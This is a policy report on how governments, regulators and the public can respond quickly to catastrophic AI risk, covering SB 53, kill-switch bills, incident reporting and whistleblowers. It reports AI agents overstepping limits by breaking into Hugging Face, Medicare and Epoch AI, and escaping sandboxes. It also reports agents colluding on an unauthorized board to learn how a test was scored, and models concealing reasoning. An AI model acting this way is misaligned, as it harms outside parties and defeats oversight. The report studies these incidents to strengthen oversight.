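# Responding quickly to catastrophic risks from advanced AI: what governments, regulators and the public can do

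## The risks, the people who can act, and the time they have

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them, and customers use them to write software, do research and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Some of the same abilities could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or a very large economic loss, and in the worst case human extinction. Experts disagree sharply about how likely that is. But Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that some risks that were hypothetical a year earlier have now been documented. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, and have got into outside databases without permission.

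How much a response can achieve depends heavily on when it comes. A model stored only on one company's computers is far easier to stop than one that thousands of strangers have copied.

### The life of a frontier model

Developers create a model through a training run, in which computers adjust a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. In a later phase called reinforcement learning, the model learns tasks by trial and error, with rewards for success. During training, the weights exist only on machines the developer owns or rents, so the developer can halt the run, return to an earlier saved copy or delete the model.

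According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Pausing work on a model does not undo what the model has already done on other people's servers.

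The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff start using the model. According to OpenAI's account, summarised by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), employees can now give the model access to more of the internet, to the company's chat system and code, and to its internal infrastructure. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the main protection therefore shifts from sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to close monitoring and alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has also built a monitor that follows a whole working session and can pause it if the model seems to be getting round a restriction. The company can withdraw a model at this stage with one decision, because all the users are employees, but withdrawing the model's work is harder because somebody has to find and check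 any code it wrote that the company now runs, perhaps including code for training its successor.

Many developers then try staged access, opening the model to vetted users first. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 after the US government asked it to limit the preview to "trusted partners" while officials assessed the model's capabilities. The public release followed on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). The developer knows who the early users are and can cancel their accounts, but they keep any knowledge they have gained from the model.

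Developers usually release a model to the public as a hosted service. Customers send requests to the developer's computers and the weights stay there, so the developer can still block an account, disable one ability or switch off the whole model. But by this stage other businesses may have built products on the model, and switching it off would hurt them.

Publishing the weights is the only stage that nobody can reverse. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Theft has the same result and can happen at any earlier stage. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, a podcast episode that argues for stronger AI laws, Wiblin (2026) called it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, but he gave no proof.

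### Four kinds of far-reaching risk

**Misuse**, in which a person uses a model as a tool for an attack, is the most familiar danger. Suppose someone with some laboratory training wants to make a pathogen but keeps running into technical problems. He asks a model for help, it refuses, and he rewords the request until a jailbreak works and the model gives him a specialist's advice. The company Gray Swan measures how often such attempts succeed. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed a 6.2% chance that a single attempt would break the biological-weapons safeguards of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

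An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 6.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.938¹⁰, or about 47%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from refusals and the developer may ban him after a few. An attacker who jailbreaks a model would also still have much to do before he had a working weapon. Still, even Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who argued that it was too early to regulate AI, called bioweapon research with AI "a real threat model, obviously" in the 80,000 Hours Podcast's *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025). A cyberattack could happen much faster than a biological attack. An attacker who uses a model to find an unknown flaw in widely used software can attack hospitals and power companies before the software's maker has fixed it.

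**Loss of control** occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. It does not require an attacker. A small version happened in September 2026, when an OpenAI model in training found a gap in the internet restrictions around its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected the breach and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. With a more capable model, the same delay could lead to catastrophe, because the model could copy its own weights to machines elsewhere and nobody at the company could then switch it off. OpenAI has since built a system that stops a job within 35 seconds of an instruction, but this helps only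 if somebody notices the problem and decides to act. Problems may become harder to notice. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* (2026), unnamed sources told the news outlet Axios that some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning.

**Systems that depend on AI can fail** even when nobody intends harm and the model does as instructed. If a hospital network, a payments company and a grid operator all relied on one hosted model, a faulty update could disrupt all three on the same afternoon. An emergency shutdown could do the same damage, and one US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, includes provisions for this. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) explains that a developer might have to move dependent services to a backup system or to an earlier version of the technology.

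**Concentration of power** is the slowest of the four risks and the hardest to measure. A company or government could keep to itself a model well ahead of everyone else's, use it to build a better one, and gain so large an economic or military advantage that courts, competitors and voters could no longer restrain it. Ball, despite his doubts about regulation, worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies come to be worth $50 trillion. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to ban superintelligence that covers a political version of this risk. Their definition includes systems able to dominate humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" (quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

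Reducing one of these risks can make another worse. For example, restricting a model to a few trusted users makes misuse less likely, but it also gives them sole access to a very powerful tool.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, contains the most influential definition so far. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

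- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded information already publicly available in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

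This definition fits biological misuse and loss of control well, but fits the other risks badly. On a plain reading, it excludes a cyberattack that a person closely directs, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful oversight. It also excludes two thousand separate thefts of a million dollars each, because no single incident passes the billion-dollar threshold. A faulty update that paralyses a hospital network matches none of the listed conduct, and a gradual concentration of power may involve no deaths or damage.

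Legislators arrived at these figures through bargaining. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's legislature also started with 100 in its RAISE Act, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). It later adopted California's wording, including the threshold of 50, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

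The AI Kill Switch Act has a much lower threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended AI conduct. SB 53's definition determines which dangers developers must plan for, whereas the federal bill's figures would determine when the government may intervene, and waiting for fifty casualties would be too late. The bill would also allow an order before anyone is hurt, for instance if a model sabotages an instruction to shut down or gains unauthorized access to its own weights.

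Both texts leave many developers out. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. In practice, that means about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The federal bill, as Anadolu describes it, would cover only companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A new model still in training or internal use would seem not to be covered, although OpenAI's September incident happened at that stage.

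### The pace of the technology and the pace of lawmaking

No single number measures how fast AI is improving, and the available ones come mostly from the companies developing it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) distinguished "High" capability, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could create unprecedented ones. Less than sixteen months later, on 7 August 2026, the company determined that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. This shift is informative, but it is not an independent measurement, because OpenAI both wrote the scale and applied it.

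Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its engineers produced about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of research quality, and full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build their own more capable successors, has not happened. Release dates are a cruder measure of progress. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public in July, and Gray Swan was listing results for GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, 131 days later. A higher version number doesn't necessarily mean a much more capable model, but every new release needs fresh testing.

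Even quick legislation can take months. SB 53 took 265 days from proposal to enactment. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than eighteen months after the legislature first passed it in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and signed amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In Congress, a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a president's veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) rates the draft SAFE AI Act as the strongest federal proposal. The act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

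Some of this slowness can be defended. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which writing rules too early may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. California responded by requiring officials to review the law's main definitions every year. If a danger arrives within months, though, people will mostly have to use powers that already exist.

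### Who can act, and how soon

Developers have the most direct means of shutting down their AI systems. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false. Cloud providers can cut off customers who rent their computers, which matters most for open-weight models because the developer has no control over copies that others run.

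Regulators such as California's Office of Emergency Services receive incident reports, while specialist government bodies such as the US CAISI and the UK AISI test models. National security officials can move faster than either, as the US government showed when it directed Anthropic to restrict its Fable 5 model. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) proposes giving the Secretary of Homeland Security a dedicated power to order a slowdown or shutdown.

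Legislatures pass laws slowly but can question company staff under oath much sooner. Courts can suspend a government order, or forbid a company's conduct, while they hear the arguments. Civil society, which here includes researchers, journalists, campaigners and the companies' own employees, can't compel anyone, but it can change what the others are willing to do. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face breach and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress.

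The table assumes that the weights have not leaked. Once they have, the developer can do little about the copies.

| Who | Within hours | Within weeks | Within months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Stop a training job, block users, disable an ability or shut down a hosted model | Repair sandboxes and monitoring; retest the model | Redesign safeguards; delay or cancel a release |
| Cloud providers | Suspend an account or cut its computing power | Search for other customers running the same dangerous model | Change contracts and checks on large customers |
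| Regulators | Take urgent incident reports and question the developer | Examine records and commission tests, where the law allows | Write detailed rules; seek penalties |
| Security agencies | Warn likely targets; ask for restrictions, or order them where a legal power exists | Test the model and brief allied governments | Set up permanent testing and response teams |
| Legislatures | Demand answers in public | Hold hearings and take sworn testimony | Pass a law or fund an agency; many duties start later |
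| Courts | Grant a temporary block in urgent cases | Decide whether to keep the block in place | Rule on whether an order or a company's conduct was lawful |
| Civil society | Raise the alarm; alert officials and the press | Run independent tests; organise public pressure | Draft bills, bring lawsuits and campaign in elections |

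## Learning of a danger in time: incident reports, inspections and whistleblowers

A government can't restrict a dangerous model until it learns of the danger. In 2026 the news often came late and from people with no legal duty to report it, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The research organisation GovAI points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of that year's incidents through independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies' own announcements and the businesses that AI agents had broken into.

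The detection delay is the time before anyone at the company notices an incident, and the reporting delay is the time the company then takes to tell an authority. Reporting deadlines shorten only the reporting delay.

### From the first sign of trouble to a warning

The developer normally has the first chance to notice a danger, because it holds the records of what its models did. An automated monitor raises an alert and an employee decides whether it is false. This can fail even when the monitor works, as in OpenAI's September incident, when the training run continued after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Detection is harder still when an agent is acting on someone else's computers, because the developer may see only odd network traffic and the victim sees an intruder without knowing whose it is.

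Open-weight models may run with nobody monitoring them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model would have no logs of the attack and so nothing to report. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent incident reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build on them.

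In California, a developer that learns of an incident reports it to the Office of Emergency Services. The enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer can amend the report later. The form suits an emergency because it takes only minutes to complete, but the official who reads it may not learn whether the model is still running or whom else it has reached.

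That official then has to triage the reports, deciding which need attention first. SB 53 requires the office to review reports from developers but only allows it to review reports from the public, and it does not specify how to rank them. Singer and colleagues count triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. In an emergency, it is probably best to find out first whether the harm is continuing, then who else is exposed, and later what caused it.

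The authority may need the company's records to answer even those questions, but SB 53 has no clause that lets the Office of Emergency Services demand logs, question engineers or inspect a laboratory. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose, large developers must send the office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also keep for five years the unredacted contents of the safety documents they publish, but the act gives the office no express right to see them.

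California's Attorney General can ask a court to order a company to hand over documents. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit may eventually establish what happened, but it is a poor way to find out within a week.

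The European Commission has more direct powers under the EU's AI Act. It can require providers of general-purpose models to supply documents and information, and it can evaluate the models, including by accessing their source code. California's November 2026 recommendations call for licensed independent verifiers to test models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

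Outside investigators should examine any serious incident, because a company has reasons to play down its own failures. GovAI notes that even the EU's reporting regime does not require an outside investigation. California's recommendations would require the Office of Emergency Services to investigate after every emergency shutdown order, but not after an incident that ended without one.

The last step is to warn other people at risk. SB 53 lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It does not mention other AI developers, companies under attack or foreign governments. Officials could presumably still warn them by phone, but the act doesn't require anyone to.

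### The deadlines and the events they cover

California's proposed deadline for developers to report incidents has changed twice. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given them 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53 allowed 15 days. In November 2026 Newsom's expert panel recommended 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the recommended limit would be 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk.

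Those recommendations are not yet law. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them and that he would issue an order the following week to let state agencies start preparing. Wolffe (2026) explains in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that a special session of the legislature would let the bills take effect immediately, but that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, is more likely to be the one who decides whether to call it.

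| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for the first report | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm |
| California's November proposal | Recommendation, with bills in draft | 48 hours; 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk | A wider range than SB 53 |
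| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents, in terms close to California's |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | In use; companies sign voluntarily | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | Serious incidents involving the model |
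| AI Kill Switch Act (US Congress) | In a House committee | 15 days | Incidents outside structured testing, in systems offered to third parties |

The EU code is the only one of the five to vary the deadline by the kind of harm. That makes sense, since a power failure can spread within hours, whereas an incident that injured someone but is already over may allow more time for a careful report. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

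SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers a "critical safety incident", so the company has to notice the event and recognise that it qualifies. The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, and need not go to the Office of Emergency Services. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. For a company just above the act's $500 million revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the act's penalty clause does not apply to them.

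The definition of an incident matters more than the number of days. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- unauthorized access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

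Press accounts tend to leave out the fourth kind, the only one a company must report before anybody is hurt. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), for example, describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialize. But the fourth definition is narrow. A model that openly broke into a bank and stole $900 million would probably not meet any of the four definitions.

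No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that three federal agencies published voluntary incident practices the day after Michael's appointment.

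The AI Kill Switch Act would create a federal duty with two large gaps. It leaves out models still in training or internal use, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in such a test and involved an unreleased model, although Ted Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would settle the exact definitions, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so it might be able to narrow these gaps.

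Congress could also stop California from tightening its rules. The introduced version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws, but she had not published the text a week later.

### The Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It told the public the next day.

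The victim went public five days after the attack began, and OpenAI took another four days to find that the agents were probably its own. Nearly all the lost time went to detecting the breach, and OpenAI disclosed it within about a day of finding it, so a shorter reporting deadline would have made almost no difference. Better monitoring might have sped up detection, and so might an official with the power to ask every large developer on 16 July whether the agents were theirs and to require an answer within hours.

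The early accounts also understated what had happened. Hugging Face had described a single agent. On 26 August, 46 days after the attack began, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

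An official acting on the July account might have asked OpenAI to withdraw one model. The August findings pointed to a failure in how OpenAI separated its agents, which could recur with any model it tested the same way. GovAI says the voluntary investigations into incidents like this one produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

Even after OpenAI had identified its agents, SB 53 did not require it to report the breach, which California officials said fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Nobody had died or been injured, and the clause on deception would have required evidence that the agents had misled OpenAI in order to defeat its controls. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

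Publicity prompted some of the checks that a formal warning should have prompted. Other developers searched their own records and found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu reported. If Hugging Face had stayed quiet, as companies often do after a breach, those earlier intrusions might well have remained unknown.

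### The Australian Medicare intrusion

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The break-in was discovered in August, and the Australian government was notified on 10 September. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that became public after the Hugging Face breach.

The government was notified on 10 September, at least 72 days after the intrusion in June and at least ten days after its discovery in August. A deadline of 48 hours from discovery would have brought the notice forward by at least eight days. A 15-day deadline might have changed nothing, because the notice would have met it if the discovery came on or after 26 August.

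During that second delay, the government responsible for the website did not know about the intrusion, although somebody else did. Its security staff therefore could not check what the agent had reached, close the gap it had used or look for the same weakness elsewhere. SB 53 would not have solved this problem even with a shorter deadline and a broader definition, because it directs routine reports to an office in California. A law meant to protect victims would have to separately require developers to tell the owner of an affected system, wherever that owner is, as soon as they identify the owner.

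### What employees can reveal

Employees can shorten both delays. They may see a danger before management accepts that it exists, and they can tell an authority about an event that the company has decided it doesn't have to report.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a danger or violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company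 need not share it with that person.

The protection is fairly strong for those who have it. A safety researcher who loses her job after reporting a danger needs to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

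But few people qualify, because a covered employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's servers may be the first to notice an AI agent running where it should not be, but he probably falls outside the definition. California's general whistleblower law still protects him if he reasonably believes he is reporting a violation of the law. It helps less when the conduct is dangerous but legal, such as failing to report an incident that falls below SB 53's threshold.

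Contractors and former employees are not covered either, although AI companies often use outside testers, and people who have resigned may be the freest to talk. California's panel recommended extending the protection to both groups. The EU's general whistleblower directive already covers them, and the AI Act applies that directive to breaches of the Act.

Whether SB 53 protects a worker also depends on whom the worker tells. Its list of recipients does not include journalists, foreign regulators or even the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. A worker who wants the act's protection is therefore better off going to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The researchers who resigned and went public in 2026 got more attention but had less legal protection.

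The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in a US House committee since May 2025. Broadband Breakfast reports that the committee has not yet held a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. A broader package introduced in April 2026, which includes support for AI whistleblowers, has got no further.

### Near misses, secrecy and too many reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are valuable because they expose a weakness before it causes such harm. Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, which nobody processed. Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself told the government and disclosed the episode in October, up to five months after the first applications.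 A more capable model with the same tendency to leave its test environment could do more harm.

Small organisations have near misses too. In October the testing company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task, and the agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. Staff redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice got back to the live one. According to Neely (2026), *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, both organisations published accounts, and Trajectory's described a lapse in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get informed consent from anyone whose systems they may affect, monitor tests while they run, and report fully afterwards.

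Neely thinks the two organisations were candid less because of any law than because each was certain the other would publish. This is plausible when the victim notices the intrusion and knows who caused it, but at first Hugging Face did neither. Voluntary publication also does not help when a company finds a near miss that nobody outside has seen.

Compulsory reporting of near misses could produce too many reports. If every odd action by an agent produced one, officials might overlook the report that mattered, and companies might send in trivial reports to protect themselves. For the largest developers, the volume looks manageable. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Even if all 80 incidents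 in Bonta's lawsuit had occurred within six months, California would have received about three reports a week from OpenAI, which a small team could read.

The objection is much stronger for the wider market. Hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, according to Matias and Zhang, and no office could review a report on every malfunction. A workable compromise would require frontier developers to report any unauthorized access to an outside system and any escape from a test environment, and let everyone else report voluntarily through a simpler channel. The first notice could stay as short as SB 53's form, with a fuller account later for serious cases. The EU code already uses staged reporting, with a final report due within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

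How secret these reports should be is a harder question. SB 53 exempts incident reports and covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Companies would probably write less candidly if competitors and opposing lawyers could read every report, and a detailed account of a new weakness could help an attacker exploit it before anyone had fixed it. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. That may help legislators, but a hospital that uses software with a newly reported weakness needs to know about it the same day.

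Officials can keep the full report confidential and still tell those at risk which software or type of system is exposed and what to do about it. They can do this in a short alert that leaves out the developer's name and how the attack worked. SB 53 does not forbid such alerts, so the Office of Emergency Services could start sending them without a new law, if the developer has told it enough to write one.

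## Judging whether the evidence calls for action

An official who receives a warning still has to decide whether it justifies restricting a model. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that American lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear when anyone should use one.

It helps to ask what somebody observed, how far the observation generalises, how severe and imminent the harm is, and who has checked the claim.

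### From a warning to a decision

What an AI system did should be considered separately from why it did it. Nobody disputed that OpenAI's agents had got into Hugging Face's systems without permission, but people disagreed about what this meant. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that by most accounts this was "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". On that reading, OpenAI ran a hacking test and failed to contain it. Others saw agents attacking a company that nobody had told them to attack. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because a model that breaks into someone else's servers whenever this helps with its task is dangerous under either description.

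Generalisation is harder to judge, because one break-in might be a freak result of one badly built test. OpenAI checked this by taking the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and planting decoy targets in the surrounding systems. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests. The behaviour was therefore repeatable, but the testers had told the model to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws), so the result is weak evidence of how a model would behave when asked to do ordinary work such as accounting.

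Restricting one model may achieve little if other models pose the same danger. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), Anthropic made this argument about the jailbreak that prompted the Fable 5 order, saying the jailbreak was narrow and could be replicated on other deployed models.

Severity and imminence are easy to confuse. A model that could help design a new pathogen is a severe danger even if it runs only on its developer's own machines and only ten employees can use it. The danger becomes imminent when somebody steals the weights or the company plans to release the model within days. Officials can usually take another week for testing if the danger is severe but not imminent, but if it is both, they may have to act on the evidence they already have.

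The company itself often checks the claim. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards. An outside check may also have little force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore be a weak check, even if its testers were good.

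### What should set off a response

A trigger is a condition set in advance that calls for a specified action when met. Companies and legislators have based triggers on what a model can do, what it has done, and the harm that has followed.

**Measured capability** is the basis of the companies' own thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

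- without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them;
- given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the higher Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

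Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers serious help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones, which could do far more damage. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows how much judgement it takes to apply them. The company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements may be true, but an outsider would struggle to say how much further the model would have to go to cross that threshold.

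A capability trigger can prompt action months before anyone is hurt, even before training ends. But somebody must first think of the danger and build a test for it. The trigger also covers only what a model could do, so a model that has modest skills but often ignores its instructions would not set it off.

**Observed behaviour** fills some of that gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lets the government act if a model hides a capability or an action from a monitoring system, or if it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Nobody has to predict how the model would do either. But the second condition is very broad, since it also covers a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, which would not justify a shutdown. To prevent such overreactions, the bill relies on a requirement that any order be proportionate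 to the incident.

Triggers based on a model's behaviour, such as concealment or resistance, can miss misuse entirely, because a model that helps an attacker exactly as he asks shows neither. These triggers also depend on someone seeing the behaviour, which is hardest when the model is good at hiding it.

**Realised harm**, such as the bill's threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, is the easiest trigger to defend in court. It can cover dangers that no tester imagined, but it may be met far too late. Suppose a worm causes $1 million of damage on the first day and the total doubles daily. Seven days later the total is $128 million, and if officials take two more days to confirm that the threshold has been passed, it reaches $512 million. A pathogen would be worse, because people might start dying weeks after the model helped, and switching off the model would not stop the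 pathogen spreading.

| Trigger | What it can catch early | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Dangerous skills, before release or during training | Dangers nobody has built a test for; a model's tendency to misbehave |
| Observed behaviour | Concealment, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised actions, before serious harm | Misuse in which the model obeys; behaviour nobody sees |
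| Realised harm | Very little, though it can reveal unforeseen dangers | Near misses; fast or delayed harm, until it is too late to prevent |

The bill has no capability trigger. The Homeland Security Secretary must find that an incident "has occurred", so even a developer's announcement that its model had reached Critical would not be enough for an order. The rival FRONTIER Act would allow an order before any incident if a catastrophic risk were imminent. It sets a lower bar for reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of that bill, notes that three of the four kinds of incident a developer must report require no harm. Requiring less evidence for a report than for a shutdown makes sense, since an unnecessary report is a very small burden.

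### What the cyber tests of Astra established

OpenAI's tests of Astra, the first model it rated Critical, show how testers can combine imperfect evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the training data, so its staff built a new version from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

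Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

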